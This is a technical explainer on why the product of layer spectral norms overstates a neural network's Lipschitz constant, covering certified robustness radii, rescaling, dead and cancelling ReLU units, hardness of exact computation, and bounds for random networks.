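# Why layer-by-layer Lipschitz bounds are loose, and which network designs tighten them

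## The product bound and what its looseness costs

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. An image classifier, for instance, takes in pixel values, returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the top score. The Lipschitz constant of such a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input.

Machine learning researchers took up the Lipschitz constant because of adversarial examples, inputs that look unchanged to a person but make a classifier err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) constructed them for every network they studied in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Testing a network against known attacks cannot rule out such inputs, since a better attack may be found later. An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant limits how fast the network's scores can change, so if the bound is small and the top score is well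 ahead, no small change to the image alters the prediction. The bound that takes the least computation is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. It is always valid but usually much too large, and the size of the change it can guarantee against shrinks by the same factor.

### Lipschitz constant, spectral norm, Jacobian

For a function $f$ from $\mathbb{R}^n$ to $\mathbb{R}^m$, the Lipschitz constant $L(f)$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

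$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

Lengths here are Euclidean: square the coordinates, add them, take the root.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer $f(x) = Wx + b$ is the largest factor by which the matrix $W$ stretches any vector, because the bias $b$ cancels in $f(x) - f(y)$. That factor is the largest singular value of $W$, also called its spectral norm and written $\|W\|$. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3, although it stretches vectors in most directions by less.

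A whole network is not linear, but close to almost any single input it behaves as if it were. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and its spectral norm is the steepest rate of change at $x$. For a differentiable network the Lipschitz constant is the largest such rate over all inputs:

$$L(f) = \sup_x \|J(x)\|.$$

As a step from $x$ in the steepest direction shrinks, the ratio of output change to input change approaches $\|J(x)\|$. No such ratio can exceed $L(f)$, so no Jacobian norm can either. Conversely, the total change in the output along the straight line from $x$ to $y$ is the integral of the Jacobian applied to the small steps, so it is at most the largest Jacobian norm times the distance from $x$ to $y$. The line has to stay inside the domain, which is why *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and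 O'Riordan, 2026) states the equality for convex domains.

ReLU, the activation function $\max(0, z)$ that most of the networks below use, has no derivative at zero. This matters little, because a Lipschitz function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume, and the supremum of the derivative's norm can skip that set. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) make this argument in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, using Rademacher's theorem.

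Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing a neural network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for a two-layer ReLU network. Practitioners therefore work with bounds.

### Multiplying the layers

Suppose $f$ feeds into $g$. Applying the definition first to $g$ and then to $f$ gives the composition rule:

$$\|g(f(x))-g(f(y))\| \le L(g)\,\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L(g)\,L(f)\,\|x-y\|.$$

Repeating this through a network with $K$ linear layers, and using the fact that ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, gives the product bound:

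$$L(\text{network}) \le \|W_1\|\cdot\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_K\|.$$

Szegedy and colleagues stated the product bound in 2013, and Scaman and Virmaux knew of no earlier upper bound for a neural network. Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each patch of an image, contribute a factor of 1. For convolutional layers, Szegedy and colleagues computed the spectral norm from a Fourier transform of the filters. For AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, they found per-layer bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Each is at most 11, but their product is about 793,000, before counting any normalization layers. With a different set of AlexNet weights, Scaman and Virmaux got 36 million.

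The product bound is attractive because it takes little computation. Power iteration finds the spectral norm of $W$ by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $W$ and its transpose, without computing the other singular values. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) estimate that recomputing the whole bound at each training step takes about as much computation as adding one example to the batch.

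The looseness of a bound is its ratio to the true Lipschitz constant, and a ratio of 1 means the bound is tight. The product bound is tight only if some change to the input receives the maximum stretch at every layer, which rarely happens in a trained network.

### From a bound to a certified radius

The margin $M(x)$ of a classifier at an input $x$ is the top score minus the runner-up score. Let the vector of scores be $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that $L$ is a valid upper bound on its constant, and add a perturbation $\delta$ to the input. For the prediction to change, some rival class has to close the gap. Say the top score falls by $a$ and the rival rises by $b$. The two changes are coordinates of a vector no longer than $L\|\delta\|$, so $a^2 + b^2 \le L^2\|\delta\|^2$, and under that constraint $a + b$ is largest when the two are equal, at $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|$. The prediction therefore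 cannot change for any perturbation shorter than

$$r(x) = \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Tsuzuku and colleagues prove this formula, and $r(x)$ is a certified radius, meaning that the prediction provably cannot change within that distance of $x$. They also give a sharper variant that replaces $\sqrt{2}\,L$ with the Lipschitz constant of the network below its last layer, times the distance between the two classes' weight vectors in that last layer. This variant tightens only the last layer's contribution, so the bound remains just as loose for the earlier layers.

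If a network has a true Lipschitz constant of 1 and a margin of 2 on some image, its certified radius is $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ with the true constant, but only 0.0141 with a product bound of 100. On a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, scaled so that black is 0 and white is 1, the larger radius covers a change of 12 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel at once. The smaller one covers a change of a single level in about a dozen pixels. The network is equally hard to fool in both cases, but the looser bound makes the radius we can prove 100 times smaller.

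Rescaling the scores does not change the radius. Multiplying every score by 100, for example, multiplies both the margin and $L$ by 100.

The usual summary over a test set is certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Correctness is required because, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out, a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so a confidently wrong prediction can also be certified. Looseness affects this measure more than it affects the radius. To count at radius 0.5, an input needs a margin of 0.71 if the bound is 1 and a margin of 71 if the bound is 100. Raising the bound from 1 to 100 with the same margins divides each radius by 100, but certified robust accuracy falls to zero if no test input has a margin of at least 71.

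A Lipschitz bound that is too small is worse than a loose one, because it produces a certified radius that is too large. This can happen by accident, since power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below and stopping it early gives an underestimate instead of a valid upper bound. Brau and colleagues describe an audit by Tobler and others in which exploiting flaws in a published certifier made it certify 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at radius 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance.

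### Three separate questions

A very large product bound can have several causes, and we can't tell which apply from the size of the bound alone. The bound may be far above the true constant, in which case the remedy is a better calculation. The true constant may itself be large, and the remedy is then a different network. Or the constant may be large only because of inputs the network will never receive, in which case the remedy is to restrict the analysis to the neighbourhood of the data. A remedy for one of these problems can leave the others unsolved.

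Tsuzuku and colleagues set out a chain of inequalities that helps to keep them apart:

$$\frac{M}{L_{\text{bound}}} \;\le\; \frac{M}{L_{\text{global}}} \;\le\; \frac{M}{L_{\text{local}}} \;\le\; \text{smallest adversarial perturbation}.$$

Here $L_{\text{global}}$ is the true Lipschitz constant over all inputs, and $L_{\text{local}}$, the local Lipschitz constant, is the same quantity over a limited region, usually a ball around one input. They estimated each step for a small image classifier trained in the ordinary way. The true global constant was smaller than the computed bound by a factor of 39.9, and the local constant was smaller than the global one by a factor of only 1.13. The perturbations found by an attack called DeepFool were 1.82 times larger than the radius the local constant would certify. The median certified radius was 0.012, against a median of 0.97 for the perturbations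 found, and most of that eightyfold gap comes from the looseness of the bound.

These factors are estimates. The true constants were unknown, so the calculation used the largest gradients found. Those can be too small but not too large, so the real looseness may be somewhat under 39.9. DeepFool may also miss the smallest perturbation. Neither correction seems likely to change which step in the chain has the largest loss.

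Calculating the bound more accurately does not make the network's true Lipschitz constant any smaller. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of a standard ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, around one photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph and reaches zero about 0.07 away, so no certified radius there can exceed that distance. Since a margin can fall by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L$ per unit of distance, the constant $L$ must be at least $10.2/(\sqrt{2}\times 0.07)$, or roughly 100. For comparison, they show a 1-Lipschitz network, which is built so that its constant cannot exceed 1. Its certified radius at the same photograph is about 0.24, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

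A small Lipschitz constant is not enough by itself to certify robustness. A network that gives every class the same score for every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but its margin is also 0, so it certifies nothing. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network may be "certifiable but useless" if training did not increase its margins.

The remaining possible source of looseness is the data, since a global constant is a worst case over every conceivable input, including static that no camera would produce. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, distinguish it from an "effective" constant, the largest Jacobian norm on and near the data. They compared the two on a toy problem small enough to inspect completely, with three overlapping classes of points in a square. The largest Jacobian norm at the training points was 135.8.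 Checking a million points spread densely over the whole square raised the maximum only to 144.2, while the product bound was 389.1. They attribute the small increase to the classifier changing fastest near its decision boundary, which runs close to the training points. This result agrees with the modest factor of 1.13 above, but a square is far easier to search than the space of images, and both measurements could miss a steep region far from any photograph.

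The product bound still holds when it is large, but it may be too loose to be useful. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, Khromov and Singh found it about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest Jacobian norm they sampled. A radius computed from that bound would be far smaller than the step between two neighbouring pixel values, so it would exclude no attack that anyone could carry out. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out.

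### Why a small sampled gradient proves nothing

The Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm over all inputs, so one way to estimate it is to compute that norm at many sampled inputs and keep the largest. The result is called the gradient lower bound. It can show that a network's Lipschitz constant is large, but not that it is small, because the norm may be larger at inputs that weren't sampled.

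*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example where CLEVER, a robustness score that estimates a local Lipschitz constant statistically from gradients at random points, goes badly wrong. The example adds a staircase function in front of an ordinary network that rounds each pixel value to one of 255 steps. The images barely change, and the network remains as sensitive as before. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and the network gets a CLEVER score that indicates high robustness.

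A staircase function with true jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a fraction $\delta$ of the step. The slope on the ramp is $1/\delta$. With a single input and $\delta$ equal to one millionth, the slope is a million, and a thousand random samples will all miss the ramps with probability 99.9%. Reducing $\delta$ makes the ramps steeper but also narrower, so samples are less likely to hit them. Goodfellow writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and here the largest slope found by sampling can be far below the true Lipschitz constant.

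*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score uses the raw class scores, which avoids gradients that vanish when an output unit saturates, and that sampling many randomly perturbed images is likely to escape a region where gradients are masked. This seems fair for networks that nobody has tampered with. Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 ImageNet images at which ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, was steepest, and computed Jacobian norms at a million mixtures of them. The distribution of norms shifted upward by less than a factor of two. The sampled maximum may therefore be quite a good estimate for an ordinary network. It still cannot go into the radius formula, which requires a bound that holds at every input, because an attacker could exploit a single input that the sample missed.

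## Why the product overstates the constant of a plain ReLU network

A plain ReLU network consists of linear layers with a ReLU after each one except the last, and has no skip connections, normalization or attention. Its product bound can still exceed its true Lipschitz constant for several reasons, all visible in its Jacobian.

### The Jacobian of a ReLU network

A hidden unit, or neuron, is active at an input $x$ if the number entering its ReLU is positive there and so passes through unchanged. Close to $x$, a layer of ReLUs therefore acts as a diagonal matrix $D$ with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one, and the chain rule gives

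$$J(x) = W_K\,D_{K-1}(x)\,W_{K-1}\cdots D_1(x)\,W_1.$$

The pattern of active units changes only where the input to some ReLU crosses zero. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) describes how these crossings divide the input space into flat-sided regions. Within each region, the network is a linear function plus a constant, so it has a single Jacobian. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest spectral norm in a finite list of matrices. The biases do not appear in the formula, but together with the weights they determine which patterns occur.

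On the border between regions, the formula can give a matrix that belongs to no region. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, give the example $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$ everywhere and so has Lipschitz constant 1. At $x = 0$, PyTorch takes the slope of both ReLUs to be 0 and returns a derivative of 2. Jordan and Dimakis prove that this problem can arise only for a set of networks with zero volume in parameter space, so it is unlikely to occur with trained weights.

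A diagonal matrix of zeros and ones never lengthens a vector, so the norm of $J(x)$ reaches the product bound only if every layer stretches some small input change $v$ by the maximum amount. First, $v$ must be a direction that $W_1$ amplifies most. Every hidden unit where $W_1 v$ has a nonzero entry must then be active, so that the ReLUs leave $W_1 v$ unchanged. Next, $W_1 v$ must be a direction that $W_2$ amplifies most, and so on up to the last layer. All these conditions must hold at the same input $x$.

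Scaman and Virmaux calculated how much of the stretch carries over from layer to layer when these directions are unrelated. They assumed that each layer amplifies one direction far more than the rest, and that its output direction and the direction the next layer amplifies most are both random and independent. Without ReLUs, two such vectors in a high-dimensional space would be almost perpendicular, so hardly any of the stretch would carry over. With ReLUs, the activation pattern that preserves the most stretch switches off the units whose contributions have the wrong sign, and the share that carries over approaches $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, as the layers get wider. A network with five linear layers has four layers of ReLUs, so the product would be too large by a factor of $\pi^4$, about 100. Scaman and Virmaux regard this as the largest improvement that correcting for misaligned neighbouring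 layers could give. In real networks the directions are not independent, and the other singular values also carry some of the stretch.

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that the product bound is tight for one linear layer with one layer of activations, provided that the weight matrix is square and, when the activations come last, not a special case such as a singular matrix. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$, some input then makes every unit active, and the Jacobian there is $W$. The bound can become loose once a second linear layer follows the activations. That is also the simplest arrangement that can approximate any continuous function, so networks restricted to the tight case would be useless for most tasks.

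### Misaligned layers and badly scaled units

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no biases:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x), \qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But $W_1$ multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, while $W_2$ does the reverse, so the true Lipschitz constant is 10.

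We can remove the excess from this network's bound without changing the function. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z/\lambda) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)/\lambda$ for any positive $\lambda$, dividing a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by $\lambda$ and multiplying its outgoing weights by $\lambda$ leaves every output the same. Doing this to the first hidden unit with $\lambda = 10$ turns $W_1$ into the identity matrix and $W_2$ into $10$ times the identity. The product bound is then 10, which is the network's true Lipschitz constant.

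Rescaling can also make the bound worse. If $\lambda$ is a million instead of 10, the spectral norms of $W_1$ and $W_2$ become 1 and a million, but the network still computes the same function. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has equivalents with arbitrarily large product bounds, so there is no limit to how loose the bound can be. A large product may therefore reflect only how the weights are divided between layers.

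The natural remedy is to search for the best scaling. Let $\Lambda_1, \dots, \Lambda_{K-1}$ be diagonal matrices with positive entries, one for each hidden layer. Then

$$L(f) \le \inf_{\Lambda_1,\dots,\Lambda_{K-1}} \|W_K\Lambda_{K-1}\|\cdot\|\Lambda_{K-1}^{-1}W_{K-1}\Lambda_{K-2}\|\cdots\|\Lambda_1^{-1}W_1\|.$$

Kuang and colleagues derive this bound by inserting $\Lambda_k\Lambda_k^{-1}$ beside each $D_k$ in the Jacobian. Diagonal matrices commute, so $\Lambda_k^{-1}D_k\Lambda_k = D_k$ and the Jacobian does not change. The derivation does not depend on the special property of ReLU, so the bound also holds for activations such as tanh, for which dividing and multiplying by $\lambda$ would change the function.

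They tested scaling on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained to classify the MNIST digits with at least 97% accuracy. The product bound was 26.78. A standard optimizer took 31 seconds to find a scaling that reduced it to 21.94. ECLipsE, a more elaborate method based on semidefinite programming, took almost five minutes and gave 17.88. Better scaling alone therefore achieved a little over half of ECLipsE's improvement. They report that the difference between the two methods nearly disappears in other settings, such as when an adaptive optimizer trained the network. They did not compute the true constant, so we don't know how loose 17.88 still is.

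Layers can be misaligned even in a network without activation functions. Suppose two square layers together compute the identity, so that $W_1 = W_2^{-1}$ and the true constant is 1. The product bound is $\|W_2\|\,\|W_2^{-1}\|$, which is the condition number of $W_2$, or its largest singular value divided by its smallest. Kuang and colleagues prove that a linear network of any depth that computes the identity has a tight product bound exactly when every layer has condition number 1, meaning that each layer stretches all directions equally. The diagonal example is a scaled version of this case, because $W_2W_1$ is 10 times the identity. Both of its matrices have condition number 10, and its product bound is too large by the same factor.

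### Neurons that are never active together

Kuang and colleagues give a much more extreme example with one unit per layer:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)).$$

The product bound is $1000 \times 1000$, or one million, but the true Lipschitz constant is 0. The inner ReLU never outputs a negative number and the outer weight is negative, so the outer ReLU never receives a positive number. The inner unit is active only when $x$ is positive, and the outer unit is a dead neuron, meaning it is never active, so the Jacobian is zero everywhere.

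Rescaling does not help, because with one hidden unit between the two weights, dividing one by a factor means multiplying the other by the same factor, and the product stays at a million. Training may not help either. The gradient through a dead neuron is zero, so its weights never change unless a regularization term shrinks them, and they still count towards the spectral norm of their layer.

It is easy to see that the neuron above is dead, but usually this depends on everything that comes before it. Kuang and colleagues describe a unit that takes in a value $z$ from an earlier layer and outputs

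$$\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(c_2 - c_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - c_1)\big), \qquad c_1 < c_2.$$

The output is constant when $z$ is below $c_1$, falls with slope $-\alpha$ as $z$ moves from $c_1$ to $c_2$, and is zero above $c_2$. If $\alpha$ is a million, the network may be extremely steep or completely flat, depending on whether any input brings $z$ between $c_1$ and $c_2$. The spectral norms of the weight matrices do not determine whether such an input exists, so we have to work out which values the earlier layers can produce.

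### Neurons that cancel

Two active neurons can also cancel each other. Consider

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_2).$$

The input weights form a column $(1,1)$ and the output weights form a row $(1,-1)$. Each has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2 whatever the biases are. If $b_1 = b_2$, the two terms cancel everywhere and the true constant is 0. If the biases differ, only one unit is active between $-b_1$ and $-b_2$, and the true constant is 1. The true constant never reaches 2, because the second ReLU would need slope $-1$ where the first has slope $+1$, and a ReLU's slope is never negative.

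No rescaling of the hidden units improves on 2. If we divide the input weights by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and multiply the output weights by the same numbers, the product becomes

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda_1^2}+\tfrac{1}{\lambda_2^2}}\;\sqrt{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2} \;\ge\; 2$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This is misalignment of a kind that scaling cannot repair. The first layer sends a change in $x$ to both units equally, while the second layer responds only to the difference between them.

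Adding more neurons makes the gap wider. Kuang and colleagues use an even number $d$ of hidden units, all with input weight 1 and with output weights that alternate between $-1$ and $1$. Both weight matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt d$, so the product bound is $d$. With equal biases, the units cancel in pairs and the function is constant. If the units with negative output weights instead have bias 1 and the rest have bias $-1$, only the former are active between $x=-1$ and $x=1$, and the slope there is $-d/2$. With 100 hidden units, the product bound is 100 in both cases, but the true constant is 0 with equal biases and 50 with the unequal ones. They prove a similar result for tanh.

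Any valid bound that depends only on the weights must hold for the worst biases, so it must be at least 50 for this 100-unit network, even when the true constant is 0. Kuang and colleagues point out that the usual semidefinite programs have this weakness because they ignore biases. The excess can grow in proportion to the width at each layer, and these factors multiply in a deep network.

### The slope restriction of ReLU

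The product bound uses only one fact about the activation function, that it never moves two numbers further apart. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identifies this as the main reason the bound is conservative. It notes that ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all have slopes between 0 and 1, and that the product does not use the lower limit. The property that an activation's slope always lies in a given interval is called slope restriction.

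An example from Kuang and colleagues shows how much this knowledge can tighten a bound. Let $s$ be an activation function and consider the function $s(\mu x) - s(\lambda x)$ with $\mu > \lambda > 0$. Its slope is $\mu$ times one slope of $s$ minus $\lambda$ times another. If the slopes of $s$ can lie anywhere between $-1$ and $1$, the best bound is $\mu + \lambda$. If they lie between 0 and 1, the two terms can no longer reinforce each other, and the bound falls to $\mu$.

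With $\mu = 3$ and $\lambda = 2$, the plain product bound is $\sqrt{13}\times\sqrt 2 \approx 5.10$, and the best rescaling reduces it to $\mu+\lambda = 5$. It cannot go lower because the bound must also hold when absolute values replace the ReLUs, since the absolute value function also never moves two numbers further apart. The resulting function, $|3x+1| - |2x|$, has slope $3 + 2 = 5$ between $x = -1/3$ and $x = 0$.

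For ReLU, slope restriction lowers the bound to 3. The true constant of $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ is only 1, since both units become active at $x=0$ and their slopes partly cancel. But $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, which has the same weights, reaches slope 3 because the first unit becomes active before the second. A bound below 3 would therefore have to account for the biases.

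Slope restriction lets us replace each matrix $D_k(x)$ in the Jacobian with any diagonal matrix whose entries are between 0 and 1, without checking whether some input produces it. The largest norm the Jacobian can have under these replacements is a valid Lipschitz bound, and it never exceeds the product of the layer norms. The table lists both bounds for the small examples.

| Function | Product bound | Product after best rescaling | Best bound from slopes in [0, 1] | True constant |
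|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$ with the diagonal matrices | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x))$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_2)$, equal biases | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, different biases | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ | 5.10 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Slope restriction makes no difference for the dead neuron, because it permits a slope of 1 at both ReLUs and only the order of the operations prevents these slopes from occurring together. Scaman and Virmaux note that computing the best slope-based bound is itself a hard problem. The semidefinite program LipSDP computes an upper bound using the same restriction.

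### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

If the weights and biases determine the constant, it might seem that a clever enough algorithm could always find it quickly. Scaman and Virmaux's proof of NP-hardness rules this out, assuming that P ≠ NP, for networks with just two linear layers. Their construction amounts to a network with a single output that adds up its hidden units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top x).$$

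At any input, the gradient is the sum of the vectors $w_i$ of the active units. Finding the Lipschitz constant therefore means choosing the subset of these vectors with the longest sum.

With three units, the subset of weight vectors with the longest sum is easy to find. Let $w_1 = (3,0)$, $w_2 = (-2,2)$ and $w_3 = (-2,-2)$. The longest vector is $w_1$, with length 3, and adding either of the others to it makes the sum shorter. Yet $w_2 + w_3 = (-4,0)$ has length 4, which is the true constant. A search that starts with the longest vector and adds others only when they lengthen the sum would stop at 3. With $n$ units there are $2^n$ subsets, and the hardness proof implies that no shortcut works for every network.

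To prove this, let $\sigma_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is active and 0 if it is not. The squared length of the gradient is then

$$\Big\|\sum_i \sigma_i w_i\Big\|^2 = \sigma^\top H \sigma, \qquad H_{ij} = w_i^\top w_j.$$

Maximizing an expression of this kind over all $\sigma$ with entries between 0 and 1 is a known NP-hard problem. Scaman and Virmaux reduce it to computing a network's Lipschitz constant. The known problem allows fractional entries, while a ReLU's slope is 0 or 1, but the two maxima agree because a convex function on a cube always reaches its maximum at a corner. To ensure that every corner corresponds to some input, they require $H$ to have full rank, which makes the vectors $w_i$ linearly independent and so allows any pattern of active units. A fast algorithm for the Lipschitz constant would therefore also solve the NP-hard quadratic problem.

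Every output weight in this network is positive, so the difficulty does not come from neurons with opposite signs. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) shows that deciding whether the constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete for networks of this form, even when each first-layer weight vector has integer entries, at most nine of them nonzero.

NP-hardness describes the worst case as networks grow, so the exact constant can still be computed when the input has few dimensions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists every linear region and takes the largest gradient. Its running time grows roughly as $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ for a network with $\ell$ linear layers, at most $n$ units in each hidden layer and $d$ inputs. With two inputs and one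 hidden layer of 100 units, that is on the order of 10,000 regions, which a computer can check easily. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image as inputs to the same hidden layer, the formula gives $100^{784}$.

*Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) proves that listing the regions is essentially optimal for low-dimensional inputs, even for two-layer networks with positive output weights. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. For deep ReLU networks, the constant can be hard to compute even when the input is a single number, as *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows. The construction divides a line into intervals, one for each way of assigning true or false to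 a set of variables, and makes the slope on each interval proportional to the number of logical conditions that the assignment satisfies. Finding the steepest interval then solves a problem that is NP-hard even to approximate within a factor of 22/21.

An approximate answer would be enough for many purposes, but the difficulty of finding one depends heavily on the number of layers. For two-layer networks with positive output weights, Das and colleagues cite algorithms that come within any chosen percentage of the true constant. For a fixed input dimension, these run in time polynomial in the network's size. For general networks with three linear layers, approximation within any constant factor is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis had proved a version of this for two non-Euclidean ways of measuring distance, and Froese and colleagues also cover the Euclidean case.

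Froese and colleagues start with a two-layer network for which it is NP-hard to decide whether the output is ever positive, and pass that output through one more ReLU. If the output is never positive, the added neuron is dead and the Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive. An approximation within any factor would have to return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so computing one would settle the NP-hard question. Unless P = NP, every upper bound that we can compute in polynomial time therefore shares the product bound's unlimited looseness: for any given factor, it overstates the constant of some three-layer network by more than that factor.

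These hardness results do not measure how loose a bound is for the networks people train in practice. Exact computation is still possible for networks of modest size. Jordan and Dimakis do it with mixed-integer programming, which takes exponential time in the worst case but is often much faster. The hardness results also concern arbitrary weights, and a designer can choose weights for which the answer is easy to verify. In the diagonal example after rescaling, the product bound is 10, and the Jacobian at any input with a positive coordinate also has norm 10. These upper and lower bounds are equal, so the Lipschitz constant is exactly 10.

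## How large the gap is in trained networks

We don't know the true Lipschitz constant of most trained networks, so we can't directly calculate how loose the product bound is. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* calls the product arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but exact methods and tighter bounds need too much computation for these networks. Khromov and Singh therefore measured the gap between the product bound and the largest Jacobian norm they could find.

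### Bracketing the constant

Write $U$ for the product bound and $G$ for the gradient lower bound. The true constant lies between them, so

$$\frac{U}{L(f)} \le \frac{U}{G}.$$

The product is therefore too large by a factor of at most $U/G$. If $U$ is 400 and $G$ is 100, the product may be four times too large, but it could also be exact if the sample missed an input where the slope is 400.

Dividing the product by a tighter upper bound gives a minimum value for the looseness instead, because the true constant may be smaller than that bound. For the MNIST network that Kuang and colleagues tested, the ECLipsE bound shows that the product is at least 1.5 times the true constant.

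Dividing the change in output between two inputs by the distance between them also gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Khromov and Singh tried this on a small network after 50,000 passes through the training data. The largest ratio for any pair was 8.84, while the largest Jacobian norm on the same data was 19.39. They used Jacobians because the pairs gave a weaker bound and the number of pairs to check grows with the square of the sample size.

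For a network with one hidden layer and a single output, no sampling is needed. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, prove that

$$L(f) \ge \tfrac12\,\|W_2W_1\|,$$

whatever the weights and biases. Let $v$ be the direction in which the linear function $W_2W_1$ rises fastest. Far enough along $v$, the active units are those whose input increases in that direction, and far enough the opposite way they are those whose input decreases. The slopes in these two places add up to $\|W_2W_1\|$, so at least one of them is half of it or more. The argument fails with a second hidden layer, where a dead neuron can make the true constant 0 while the product of the matrices is not.

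### Networks with random weights

Training starts from random weights, so random networks are a natural baseline. A common scheme, He initialization, draws the weights of a square layer with $n$ units from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$. On average, such a layer followed by ReLU preserves the squared length of its input. But when $n$ is large, the layer's spectral norm is near $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.83, because an $n \times n$ matrix of standard normal entries has a largest singular value near $2\sqrt n$ and the initialization scales it by $\sqrt{2/n}$. The product of the spectral norms of ten such layers is about 33,000.

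The actual slope at a typical input is far smaller. In *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) consider a network with $d$ inputs, $L$ hidden layers of $N$ units, and one output whose weights have variance 1. They prove that the gradient at any fixed nonzero input very probably has length of order $\sqrt d$. The result requires a large enough $d$, a width $N$ of at least a constant times $L^2\ln(eL)$, and biases that are zero or symmetrically distributed around zero.

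Ten square hidden layers satisfy these conditions if they are wide enough. The output weights form a vector of length about $\sqrt n$, so the whole product is about $33{,}000\sqrt n$. The gradient is of order $\sqrt n$, so the ratio is of order 33,000. This ratio uses the gradient at a single input, which is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it would overstate the looseness if the gradient were much larger at some other input.

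For sufficiently wide networks without biases, Dirksen and colleagues rule that out. With high probability,

$$L(f) \le C\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)} \quad\text{if}\quad N \ge C\,d\,L^4\ln^2(eL),$$

where $C$ stands for constants that do not depend on the network. Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ by only 1.8, while the product gains a factor of 2.83 with every layer. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, for widths of at least a constant times $dL^6\ln(eL)$, so the slow growth with depth is real.

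The proof starts from the fact that, at any one input, the norm of the hidden layers' Jacobian is very probably below a fixed constant. Without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number leaves the Jacobian unchanged, so only inputs of length 1 matter. Dirksen and colleagues cover the unit sphere with a finite grid of points and bound the Jacobian at all the points simultaneously. They then show that an input close to a grid point activates nearly the same units in every layer, so its Jacobian cannot differ much from the one at that point.

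In a network this wide, the first hidden layer has a spectral norm near $\sqrt2$ and each later hidden layer has one near 2.83. For ten hidden layers, leaving out the output layer, the product of these norms is about 16,000. The true Lipschitz constant of the hidden layers has a proven upper limit that does not depend on depth, so the ratio of the product to the true constant must grow exponentially with depth.

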